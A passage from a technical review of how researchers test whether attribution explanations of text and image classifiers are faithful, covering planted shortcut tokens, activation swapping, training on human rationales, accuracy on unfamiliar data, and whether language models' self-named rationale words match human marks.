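The removal scores only partly support the paper's claim that these explanations are faithful. The paper gives no scores for removing random words, so it's unclear how much of the English score of 0.417 would result from removing any words at all. The comparison also removes the words with the most attention in each model. These words differ between models, so a difference in scores could come from a change in the explanation, a change in the model, or both. Removing the human-marked words from the same posts for both models, and then removing the same number of random words instead, would directly test whether rationale training made the model depend more on the marked words.

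## Planting evidence and tracing it inside the model

Annotators can mark the words that support a label, but they can't see which words a classifier used. Two kinds of test depend less on their opinion. In one, researchers plant a token that determines the label in training, confirm that the classifier relies on it, and check whether an attribution method ranks it first. In the other, they trace evidence through the network by swapping activations (the numbers its parts compute) between runs on an intact text and a copy with the evidence masked.

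### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, worked with film-review sentences, full film reviews from IMDb, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They planted three kinds of shortcut, all made of invented tokens that never occur in the original texts:

- One token determines the label, with a different token for each label.
- One token determines the label, but only if a further token appears in the same text.
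- Two tokens appear together, and their order determines the label.

To create the extra training examples, they inserted the tokens at random positions in random texts and assigned the label that the shortcut required, whatever the text said. This made each training set 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted just one of the two tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the label, so that neither token was informative alone.

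They then checked that the models had learned the shortcut. On test texts that all contained it, BERT models trained with the shortcut were right at least 99.7% of the time, while those trained on the original data were right 50% of the time. The rest of each text was unrelated to its new label, so only the planted tokens could explain the difference. An LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, passed the same check. This check shows that the models use the shortcut without relying on any attribution method.

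The table shows precision on the full film reviews, meaning the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted. Bastings and colleagues looked at the top token for the first shortcut and the top two for the others. Gradient length is the length of a token's gradient vector.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
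|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

With the LSTM, all four methods find the shortcut every time when it is a single token, but none scores above 0.81 when it needs two. Gradient length is clearly the best method for BERT and one of the worst for the LSTM on two-token shortcuts. A method that passes the easiest test on one network may therefore fail on a slightly harder shortcut or a different network.

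Small choices within a method matter as much. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient vectors instead of taking their length lowers precision on the single token from 0.99 to 0.41. Integrated gradients reaches 0.99 when its path starts from mask symbols but 0.59 when it starts from zeros. Each figure comes from a single training run, though gaps this large are unlikely to be noise.

Input-times-gradient often misses a token that BERT certainly uses, so its flat agreement scores in Ferreira and colleagues' rationale-training experiments are probably weaker evidence than the flat scores from DecompX.

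Attention did poorly in a similar test. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Because the labels were random, only these articles could help a model predict them. A recurrent network with attention was more than 97% accurate, but the articles received only 8.6% of its attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. In a variant where only the articles in the first half of the review mattered, those articles received 15.9% on average over 11 training runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. Equally accurate models can evidently have very different attention patterns.

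*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tests attribution on natural sentences instead. The researchers asked language models to choose between a singular and a plural verb, and counted how often one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the verb's subject. On BERT, gradients succeeded 77.5% of the time and random scores 8.0%. On Llama-3.2-1B, gradients succeeded only 28.3% of the time and random scores 24.1%. AttnLRP, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the tokens, reached 77.5% on BERT and 88.4% on Llama. The advice to use gradient length on BERT therefore doesn't seem to extend to newer models. This test gives weaker evidence about what a model uses than a planted token does, because grammar determines which word should matter and the researchers didn't confirm that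 the models relied on that word.

### Why natural shortcuts are harder to find

An invented token has no other meaning, appears with the wrong label only if the researcher puts it there, and can move a prediction from uncertainty to near certainty. A real word such as "Spielberg" may shift a film-review classifier's prediction only slightly, and the same review probably also contains "wonderful". *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) reports that planted tokens in Yelp reviews get smaller SHAP values as their correlation with the label weakens.

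Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) objected in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* that earlier studies had planted only extreme shortcuts. They trained GPT-2, an early text-generating model, on film reviews in which one actor's name was linked to positive reviews and another's to negative ones. When the names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy was 77% on reviews with their original names and 33 points lower when the inserted name pointed to the wrong label. When the names appeared in 1%, the model misclassified every review whose inserted name pointed to the wrong label. A weaker shortcut, in which each name appeared in 0.1% of reviews and matched its label 80% of the time, lowered accuracy by only 4 points. That drop would still matter to someone using the classifier, but the shortcut might barely show in attribution scores for a single review.

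A pattern that naturally correlates with a label may also have no effect on the model. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a language model to propose surface patterns, kept those that correlated with a label, and edited each one out of texts while preserving the meaning. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. On sentiment data, they confirmed none. Other shortcuts may remain, since the search covers only patterns that the language model proposes.

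Researchers who plant a shortcut know what an explanation should highlight if the model relies on it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, with a hospital tag on every image from one age group. They compared saliency maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. Four saliency methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for a network that relied on the tag, and between 0.46 and 0.61 for one that didn't, so a map could easily highlight the tag even when the network didn't use it. All the methods did badly when the shortcut was a blurred background.

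In a study with 200 participants, Adebayo and colleagues also asked whether people would recommend a dog-breed classifier that relied on a shortcut. Of the explanation types tested, only one that scored named concepts, including the shortcut itself, led participants to reject the classifier conclusively, and only when they knew which shortcuts to look for.

A planted-token test shows that a model uses one particular token, and whether an attribution method can find it. It doesn't show that another model uses the words people marked. A developer can use the test to choose an attribution method by planting several shortcuts in copies of the training data, training the same kind of model on each copy, and keeping the method that finds the shortcuts most reliably.

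Bastings and colleagues planted their tokens in test texts from the same source as the training data, so their precision figures may not hold on unfamiliar data. A researcher could easily extend the test by inserting the same tokens into restaurant reviews and labeling them by the shortcut's rule, without collecting real labels. If the model trained on film reviews stays near 100% accuracy on these restaurant reviews, it still uses the tokens, and any drop in precision is a failure of the attribution method.

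### Swapping activations

To trace "cold" and "rude" through a classifier, a researcher runs the intact soup review and stores the output of every attention head. The researcher then runs a copy with mask symbols in place of the two words, but swaps in one head's stored output. If this swap makes the classifier more confident that the review is negative, that head carries information about the masked words that affects the prediction. Like removal tests, swapping measures how much the words matter, but it also locates the parts of the network that carry their effect.

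Eshuijs and colleagues applied this to the actor linked to negative reviews, replacing the actor's name with a random one of the same token length. The main path they found ran from the first feed-forward network to a few attention heads in the last two layers. To test this path, they ran the model on reviews containing the random name and restored only the activations along the path.

| Accuracy, % | Random name | Negative actor | Random name, path restored |
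|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 83.1 | 63.5 | 72.1 |
| Negative reviews | 72.2 | 88.8 | 83.6 |

The path reproduced about 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones. Switching off the heads reduced the average loss caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6. These figures come from the model's own predictions, so they are direct evidence that the model uses the name and that much of the name's effect passes through these components.

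### Agreement and recoverable circuits in news sentences

In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined swapping with human rationales. They used 2,762 sentences from US news outlets. Trained annotators had labelled half of the sentences as biased and marked the words responsible, an average of 1.7 tokens per biased sentence. The researchers trained base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, with and without rationale training, to vary how closely the models agreed with people. All the models had F1 scores between 0.80 and 0.87.

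The table gives the ROC AUC for three attribution methods.

| Model | Final-layer attention | Attention rollout | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.523 | 0.497 | 0.583 |
| BERT-base, rationale-trained | 0.476 | 0.506 | 0.566 |
| BERT-large | 0.554 | 0.515 | 0.621 |
| BERT-large, rationale-trained | 0.487 | 0.496 | 0.535 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.492 | 0.426 | 0.687 |
| RoBERTa-base, rationale-trained | 0.575 | 0.465 | 0.674 |
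| RoBERTa-large | 0.470 | 0.484 | 0.620 |
| RoBERTa-large, rationale-trained | 0.512 | 0.522 | 0.661 |

Rationale training didn't reliably raise agreement with human annotations in this study. Although the penalty covered final-layer attention, that method's ROC AUC fell in both BERT models and rose only modestly in both RoBERTa models. In BERT-base, scaled attention improved from 0.623 to 0.658 on the validation sentences used to choose the penalty weight, but fell from 0.583 to 0.566 on the test sentences. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when rationale training does raise agreement.

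For the swapping experiment, Chen and colleagues masked the marked words and ranked all the attention heads by how much restoring each one changed the output. They call the top-ranked heads a circuit and evaluate it with two measures:

retention = G_restored / |G|,

rescue = G_restored − G_replaced.

G is a gap in the average predicted probability of bias on intact text. G_restored is the gap on masked text when the circuit's heads are given their activations from the intact text. G_replaced is the gap on intact text when those heads are given their activations from the masked text. Retention is near 1 if the circuit alone recovers the original gap. Rescue is positive if the circuit recovers more of the gap than the rest of the network preserves without it.

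In ordinary BERT-base, G was 0.306. Restoring ten heads recovered a gap of 0.089, while replacing the same ten in intact text left a gap of 0.248, so retention was 0.29 and rescue was −0.16. With 30 heads, the recovered gap was 0.173 and the remaining gap was 0.083, which raised retention to 0.57 and rescue to 0.09. The next table shows the results for 30 heads in all eight models.

| Model | Gap on intact text | Retention | Rescue |
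|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.306 | 0.57 | 0.091 |
| BERT-base, rationale-trained | 0.120 | 0.57 | 0.038 |
| BERT-large | 0.016 | 0.92 | −0.001 |
| BERT-large, rationale-trained | 0.063 | 0.41 | 0.006 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.126 | 0.29 | 0.035 |
| RoBERTa-base, rationale-trained | 0.087 | 0.49 | 0.046 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.047 | 0.07 | 0.019 |
| RoBERTa-large, rationale-trained | 0.071 | 0.03 | −0.035 |

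Models with high agreement didn't consistently have a recoverable circuit. Ordinary RoBERTa-base has the highest ROC AUC, 0.687, but a retention of only 0.29, while BERT-base has a retention of 0.57 with a ROC AUC of 0.583. Across the eight models, the best ROC AUC has a rank correlation of −0.31 with retention and −0.05 with rescue. Eight models are too few to rule out a real relationship in either direction.

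Several of the retention figures are hard to interpret. BERT-large's high figure of 0.92 is a share of a gap of only 0.016, and replacing the same 30 heads in intact text left that gap almost unchanged. Thirty heads are about a fifth of the 144 in a base model but only 8% of the 384 in a large one, which may partly explain RoBERTa-large's low scores. The study did not compare these results with those from 30 random heads.

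It is also unclear whether the gap measures the difference between biased and unbiased sentences, as the paper says, or between intact and masked text. The second interpretation better fits the results with only one head restored, where the gap is within 0.003 of zero in seven of the eight models even though the masked sentences still contain all their unmarked words.

Low retention doesn't mean that a model ignores the marked words, since their influence may be spread over many heads. High retention is better evidence of use, but Chen and colleagues measured every effect on the output of a probe rather than on the classifier's own prediction. The probe was a separate logistic regression trained on the final representation of the classification token, chosen so that one procedure would suit both BERT and RoBERTa. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable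 Language Models* that a probe shows that information is decodable, not that the model uses it. A head could therefore change the probe's output without changing the classifier's. The two effects probably overlap, because the probe and the classifier start from the same representation, but measuring the effect on the classifier's own output, as Eshuijs and colleagues did, would show directly whether a head affects the prediction.

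Mask symbols may be unfamiliar to the classifier, as in removal tests. Swapping one name for another, as in the film reviews, keeps the text natural. For the soup review, a researcher could use "hot" and "kind" instead of mask symbols, though this replaces the evidence with its opposite rather than removing it.

Neither swapping study tested its circuit on text from a different source. A film-review classifier might process "cold" and "dull" through different heads, so a circuit found on film reviews may not account for its predictions about restaurants. To check, a researcher would need to repeat the swaps on restaurant reviews and compare the circuit with the same number of randomly chosen heads. They wouldn't need sentiment labels if they measured the change in the classifier's own output, but someone would still have to decide which words to replace.

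## Does higher agreement go with better accuracy on unfamiliar data?

Developers often want a model to agree with people because they hope it will then stay accurate on data they can't check. They reason that people mark cues that still work in a new domain, so a classifier whose scores match those marks should lose less accuracy there than one that relies on shortcuts.

This argument assumes that agreement with human annotations reflects which evidence the model uses. Even if it does, annotators may have left out cues that would also have worked in the new domain, and a word they marked, such as "cheesy", can change its meaning there.

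Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, formalize a version of the argument for images. They divide each image into an object and its background, and assume that the object indicates the label in the same way everywhere. A model that ignores the background then gives the same output when only the background changes. They also prove that the best model restricted to part of the object can't do better than the best model that uses all of it. Both results are about what the model uses, so they apply to a model with high agreement only if its saliency map is faithful.

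Another of their results is wrong. They claim that if the mix of labels stays the same, the mean squared error changes by at most four times the change in the model's average output. Suppose half the labels are 1 and half are −1, and the background matches the label in the training images but matches the opposite label in the new ones. A model that follows the background has an average output of 0 on both sets, but its mean squared error rises from 0 to 4. A stable average output therefore doesn't rule out a harmful shortcut.

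### Small gains in sentence inference

In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) tested the argument on a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Models can often take a shortcut by guessing the answer from the second sentence alone. The researchers trained BERT on about 550,000 sentence pairs with the attention penalty that Pieke later adopted, applying it to three of the 12 heads in the last layer. The marked words were those that annotators had highlighted or used in a written explanation. For a swimming dog and a dog asleep in bed, for example, the words taken from the explanation were "dog", "sleeping" and "swims".

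The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over 25 random seeds. The training data comes from SNLI, and SNLI-hard contains the SNLI test pairs that a model couldn't get right from the second sentence alone. MNLI covers other kinds of text, and its figures are averages of two test sets.

| Training | SNLI | SNLI-hard | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 89.77 | 79.36 | 72.40 |
| Shuffled marks | 89.50 | 78.84 | 71.37 |
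| Human marks | 90.17 | 80.15 | 73.28 |

The gains from human marks are statistically significant but small on all of these sets. Accuracy fell by 17.4 points between SNLI and MNLI without marks, and by 16.9 with human marks. Pieke's gains on unfamiliar reviews were similarly small.

The shuffled marks are a good control because Stacey and colleagues shuffled them separately within each of the two sentences, which kept the first sentence's share of the target attention the same. Rationale training made the model attend more to the first sentence, which should weaken the shortcut. Training on the shuffled marks also encouraged this but lowered accuracy, so the choice of words within the sentences seems to have mattered.

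Results on two harder test sets are less clear. HANS contains sentence pairs on which simple rules fail, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another if all its words appear in the other. Accuracy on HANS rose from 56.8% to 58.4%, but the gain was not significant after a correction for the number of test sets. On ANLI, where people wrote examples to fool models, accuracy fell from 31.8% to 31.4%. Random guessing among the three labels would do about as well, so ANLI could hardly have shown a benefit.

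How a model uses human explanations can also determine whether they raise or lower accuracy. Stacey and colleagues adapted an earlier system that writes explanations before it chooses a label. The adapted system scored 1.0 points higher than plain BERT on SNLI but 0.9 points lower on MNLI.

### Unseen datasets, contrast sets and functional tests

In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared how well many forms of rationale training work on unfamiliar data. They trained BigBird, the model that Ferreira and colleagues later studied, on film-review sentences or on sentence pairs from e-SNLI. They combined three sources of attribution scores with six penalty formulas. For some of these combinations, the table shows accuracy on the reviews and F1 on the sentence pairs, both in percent. The ranking penalty only requires marked words to score above unmarked ones. The learned extractor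 is a model trained to produce the attribution scores.

| Training | Film sentences (familiar) | Amazon | Yelp | Full film reviews | e-SNLI (familiar) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Input-times-gradient, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Input-times-gradient, ranking penalty | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
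| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| Learned extractor, cross-entropy | 94.1 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 40.9 |

All five models scored within about a point of each other on familiar film sentences but differed by more than 20 points on full film reviews. Absolute error was the best penalty overall for sentiment. No penalty was consistently best for sentence pairs. The ranking penalty did badly on reviews but did well on sentence pairs when used with input-times-gradient. Joshi and colleagues suggest absolute error is neither too strict nor too loose for sentiment, but they also list it among the penalties that are too strict.

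The learned extractor's poor results are consistent with the distinction between matching human marks and identifying the evidence the model uses. Joshi and colleagues trained the extractor to match the marks and to support the task, but not to be faithful, and they suggest that this may explain the poor results.

These figures are averages over only three seeds, and the models without rationales varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points on full film reviews, compared with 1.3 for input-times-gradient with absolute error. On the three unfamiliar review sets, the gains from input-times-gradient with absolute error are each only about 1.5 times their standard error. The improvement on MNLI with the ranking penalty is more certain, at nearly three times its standard error.

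Another comparison varied how many training examples had marks. When the marked examples were chosen at random, accuracy on full film reviews was 92.4% with 5% marked, 86.2% with 15%, 89.8% with 50% and 95.5% with 100%. It's hard to see why tripling the number of marked examples would lower accuracy by six points, so much of this variation is probably noise.

Joshi and colleagues also replaced the marks made for each text with a list of sentiment words, marking those words wherever they occurred. With input-times-gradient and absolute error, this gave accuracies of 92.0%, 94.1% and 95.8% on the three unfamiliar review sets, almost the same as with the original marks. At least in this task, annotators may therefore add little beyond the general information that sentiment words matter.

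The other two kinds of test used altered or artificial texts. A contrast set contains small edits to real examples, such as changing "big dog" to "small dog". A model is consistent on an example if it gets the original and all the edited versions right. Consistency on film reviews rose from 73.9% to 81.5% with individual marks and to 83.5% with the word list. For sentence pairs, accuracy on the edited examples rose from 43.7% to 52.0%, but consistency barely changed, from 16.8% to 17.5%.

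Functional tests use templates to check abilities such as handling negation or typos. Input-times-gradient models failed less often than the model without rationales, attention gave mixed results, and the learned extractor did worse. The word list was less useful on these tests, and Joshi and colleagues suspect that harder examples need marks specific to each text.

### Comparing different models

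The studies above test whether training on human marks helps. Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?*, checked whether models that agree more with people generalise better, using eight sentence-inference models that had not been trained on marks. These included base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They compared each model's integrated-gradients scores with the words in people's written explanations. A model that always scores common words highly could seem to agree with people, so they subtracted from each correlation the correlation with an explanation of a different example.

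The researchers expected models with high agreement to do better on HANS, but found no significant correlation. Across three ways of turning the explanations into word scores, the correlations between agreement and HANS accuracy were 0.04, −0.21 and 0.23. On ANLI, one version of agreement correlated with accuracy at 0.42, but this was entirely due to a very simple model that scored low on both agreement and accuracy. Without that model, the correlation was −0.04.

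This null result is only weak evidence against the argument. The researchers measured agreement only on examples that the models got wrong, because annotators had explained only those. The explanations also covered why a model might have made the mistake, so a high score could mean that the model relied on the evidence people expected to mislead it. With five runs of each of eight models, a modest relationship would also be easy to miss.

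### When random marks work as well

A penalty can raise accuracy on unfamiliar data even if its targets are meaningless, because it can act as regularisation, a restriction that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. This can keep the model from fully learning a shortcut. To attribute a gain to the human annotations, a researcher has to show that a penalty using them raises accuracy more than a penalty of the same form with uninformative annotations.

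*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) ran this check on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture. If most training questions about sports have the answer "tennis", a model can answer "tennis" without looking at the picture. The VQA-CP benchmark is designed to expose this shortcut by having different common answers in its training and test questions. Two methods that make models more sensitive to the regions people marked, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on it by 8 to 10 points.

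The researchers repeated the training with the human importance scores flipped, and again with random scores. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Marks | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Flipped | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
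| Random, changing during training | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 |

Pointing the model at the wrong regions helped as much as pointing it at the right ones. Every version also did worse on the training questions, which suggests that the gain came from weakening the memorised answers. To test that explanation, Shrestha and colleagues dropped the marks and added a penalty that pushes the scores for all answers, including correct ones, towards zero. Applying the penalty to 1% of the training data raised test accuracy to 48.9%. Forgetting common answers is harmful on a version of the benchmark where they stay the same between training and test data. On that version, HINT and SCR with human marks lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

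Human marks increased agreement without any extra gain in accuracy. The most influential region was among the three most relevant ones in 30% of correct answers for HINT and 20% for SCR, both higher than with flipped or random marks.

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, used the same kind of control and got a different result. Their method trains the model to answer correctly from the marked regions alone, to be uncertain when it sees only the other regions, and to give those regions low attribution scores. It also directly rewards agreement with the human marks. They tested it on three sets of visual questions in which the common answers had shifted.

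| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| No marks, random regions hidden | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| VisFIS, random marks | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |
| VisFIS, human marks | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |

Here the human marks helped on all three sets and random marks hurt, so regularisation alone can't explain the gains. The two results are compatible because the methods differ. VisFIS trains the model to answer correctly from the marked regions alone, and random marks will often miss the evidence. HINT and SCR, which only adjust the model's sensitivity, reached 38.0% and 37.3% on CLEVR-XAI, less than hiding random regions did. Their large gains on VQA-CP seem to depend on how strongly that benchmark rewards forgetting common answers.

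### Recent evidence from images

Hong and colleagues trained image classifiers on one of four photo collections and tested them on the other three. In their method, ALIGN, a small network learns which part of each picture supports the label, and a penalty pulls the classifier's saliency map towards that part. Classifiers trained with ALIGN were more accurate than those trained the ordinary way in eight of the 12 pairings of training and test collections. The average gain was 1.3 points, but individual results ranged from 6.6 points better to 7.6 points worse.

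No person marked these images, so the result is stronger evidence for the use of task-relevant regions than for agreement with people. Hong and colleagues also tried other masks. The next table gives accuracy in percent on test images from the same collection as the training images.

| Mask used in the penalty | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.61 | 80.31 | 99.95 | 81.76 |
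| Pixel brightness | 86.90 | 78.79 | 99.86 | 80.13 |
| General segmentation model | 85.51 | 77.66 | 99.80 | 79.70 |
| Learned by ALIGN | 86.91 | 80.23 | 99.98 | 82.54 |

On VOC2007, directing the classifier to bright pixels worked as well as using the learned mask. The brightness mask also beat the segmentation model's mask on all four collections, perhaps because that model often outlined the surroundings instead of the object. According to the paper, both the brightness and segmentation masks improve on using no mask, but for accuracy this is true only of the brightness mask on VOC2007. Results for the brightness control on the unfamiliar collections would also be useful.

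In *CAMAL*, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of network on breast ultrasound scans and images of pets and flowers. They used accurate outlines of the objects, with a loss term that rewards saliency inside the outline and discourages it elsewhere. They compared this with ordinary training and with another loss term whose rough target regions came from CLIP, a model trained on images and text.

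CAMAL and the rival differed much more in agreement than in accuracy. For one network on the pet photos, intersection over union with the outlines was 67% for CAMAL and 2.5% for the rival. Accuracy averaged 88.7% for CAMAL and 87.5% for the rival over all 18 combinations of network and dataset, and CAMAL was ahead in only half of them. In a separate set of runs, CAMAL averaged 88.8% and ordinary training 85.6%. More than half of the improvement over ordinary training therefore seems achievable with saliency maps that hardly overlap the object.

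CAMAL's maps also did better in removal tests, so the higher agreement seems to reflect more than a change in how the maps look. But Hundal and colleagues tested accuracy on held-out images from the same datasets, where a model that relies on a shortcut can still score well. Making better use of the object might improve accuracy more on photographs from another source.

### Selecting more evidence and more distraction

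Some models select a few sentences and then predict from those alone, so their rationales are faithful in the sense that the rest of the text cannot affect the prediction. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) tests whether training such a model to select the sentences people marked helps it ignore a misleading sentence. For example, for the claim that Jennifer Lopez was married, the researchers added a sentence to the text saying that Jason Bourne was unmarried. The altered texts come from the same source as the training data, but the models had not been trained on such insertions.

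On the FEVER claim-checking dataset, training on human marks raised accuracy on the original data from 87.8% to 90.2%. Inserting a misleading sentence lowered accuracy to 82.6% without human marks and 81.4% with them. On two question-answering datasets, human marks also improved the original score, but the inserted sentence removed almost all of that gain. The model trained on human marks therefore did about as well as the other under attack, but its scores fell further.

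Chen and colleagues then divided the FEVER results by what the model had selected. The table covers texts that begin with the misleading sentence. Overall accuracy on these texts was 83.0% without human marks and 84.9% with them.

| Sentences selected | Share of texts, no human marks | Accuracy | Share of texts, human marks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human evidence, not the inserted sentence | 32% | 91.1% | 11% | 92.4% |
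| Both | 34% | 83.3% | 77% | 85.5% |
| Inserted sentence, not the human evidence | 22% | 73.6% | 12% | 74.1% |
| Neither | 12% | 77.7% | under 1% | 68.0% |

Training on human marks raised the share of texts in which the model found the evidence from 66% to 88%, but it also raised the share in which the model selected the misleading sentence from 56% to 88%. The model had apparently learned to select sentences that resemble evidence, and the misleading sentence was written to resemble the claim. If the model had left that sentence out whenever it found the evidence, and kept the accuracy in the first row, its overall accuracy would have been about 90%, the same as without the attack.

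Training the model to ignore inserted sentences worked better. Chen and colleagues added two random Wikipedia sentences to each training text and penalised the model for selecting them. Accuracy under attack rose from 81.4% to 86.1% with human annotations, and from 82.6% to 87.0% without them. An agreement score on ordinary texts would not reveal this vulnerability to attack, because those texts contain no sentence designed to pass as evidence.

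### Does faithful agreement predict accuracy?

Agreement is evidence of use only if the scores are faithful, so it might predict accuracy better for faithful explanations. Ying and colleagues checked this on 4 million predictions for familiar and shifted questions, made by models trained on CLEVR-XAI. They measured agreement as a rank correlation with the human marks, and used comprehensiveness and sufficiency to sort the explanations into three levels of faithfulness.

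For the most faithful explanations, agreement was strongly related to accuracy. The curve fitted to them gives about a 90% chance of a correct answer at the highest agreement and about 12.5% at the lowest. For the least faithful explanations, agreement was almost unrelated to accuracy.

This supports the argument for individual predictions, though Ying and colleagues caution that the trend may not be causal. For example, a simple question about one large object might make it easier both to find the right region and to answer correctly.

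The pattern doesn't hold when choosing between models. Across models, the correlation between average agreement and accuracy was only 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19. The next table compares versions of the same model on CLEVR-XAI and shows why a high average can mislead. Agreement is on a scale where 100 is a perfect rank correlation.

| Training | Agreement | Accuracy on shifted questions |
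|---|---|---|
| No marks | 28.8 | 36.8% |
| Reward for agreement only | 37.2 | 41.6% |
| Correct answers from marked regions only | 16.3 | 40.9% |
| Full VisFIS | 22.7 | 43.8% |

Rewarding agreement improved accuracy, but the most accurate model had lower agreement with human annotations than the model trained without them. A developer who chose a model by agreement would therefore have rejected the most accurate one.

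Ying and colleagues also tried to predict each model's accuracy on shifted questions from measurements on familiar ones. Accuracy on familiar questions alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on shifted questions. Adding agreement and faithfulness gave 0.861, while adding the model's average confidence gave 0.907. Ferreira and colleagues likewise found no clear relationship between agreement and accuracy on unfamiliar reviews across their training runs.

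### Designing a fair test

To test whether human marks improve accuracy, a researcher needs to compare them with both random marks and no marks. Random marks can lower accuracy, so comparing only with them can exaggerate the benefit of human marks. On CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS was 10.5 points better with human marks than with random ones, but only 4.7 points better than the best model without marks. Comparing only with models trained without marks, a researcher would have wrongly credited human marks for the gains on VQA-CP.

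The random marks should cover as many words as the human ones, which can be ensured by shuffling the human marks within each text. Flipped marks are a harsher control because they reward attention to the words people left unmarked, but they usually cover far more words, as in Pieke's experiment. A penalty that needs no marks, like the one Shrestha and colleagues devised, tests the regularisation explanation directly. Each version should get the same amount of tuning on familiar data.

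Accuracy on unfamiliar data varies more between runs than accuracy on familiar data, so the number of seeds matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of g points at the usual 5% significance level, each kind of training needs roughly

n = 16 × s² / g²

runs, where s² is the variance between runs, averaged over the two kinds of training. For the gains that Joshi and colleagues report for input-times-gradient with absolute error, this comes to between nine and 12 runs, instead of three.

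The researcher should also report accuracy separately for texts where the model used the evidence and texts where it didn't. This requires labels and human-marked evidence for a sample of the unfamiliar texts. For a model that selects sentences, the selection shows what it could have used. An ordinary classifier counts as having used the evidence in a text if removing the marked words lowers its confidence more than removing the same number of random words.

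Overall accuracy is then the average of the two groups' accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the texts. If human marks help by making the model use the evidence, the "used" group should grow and should be the more accurate of the two. If accuracy rises by a similar amount in both groups while their shares stay the same, regularisation is the more likely explanation.

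## When a language model states its rationale in words

A user can give a language model the soup review, get the label "negative", and then ask which words led to that label. The model might reply "cold, rude". This reply doesn't include scores, so the words can't be ranked to draw an ROC or precision-recall curve. Researchers use token F1 instead.

Gradients and attention weights come from the computation that produced the label, though they may describe it badly. The list of words comes from a further run of the model, in which it generates a suitable answer to a new question. Even if "waiter" had determined the label, "cold, rude" would still be a suitable answer, because that is what people usually say about such a review. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) points out that people, too, can give convincing reasons even for choices whose outcomes an experimenter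 has secretly manipulated.

### Asking for the words

*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared words that models named with words that attribution methods ranked highest. The study used e-SNLI, the claim-checking dataset FEVER, and short medical biographies labelled with the person's profession. The models were Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and two versions of GPT. In the main comparison, the prompt asked for exactly as many words as the annotators had marked. If the model names that number, token F1 equals the share of its chosen words that annotators marked.

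The table gives token F1 in percent, averaged here over the three open models, before and after fine-tuning on the labels.

| Dataset | Named words, before | Named words, after | Input-times-gradient, before | Input-times-gradient, after | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 42.9 | 36.6 | 40.2 | 46.1 | 26.5 |
| FEVER | 25.3 | 26.5 | 34.2 | 37.9 | 33.9 |
| Medical biographies | 51.3 | 51.8 | 41.2 | 42.5 | 22.0 |

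Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that attribution methods usually agree better with human annotations than the words the models name do, especially after fine-tuning. That holds for e-SNLI and FEVER, but on the biographies, where the models already did well, the words they name agree better on average.

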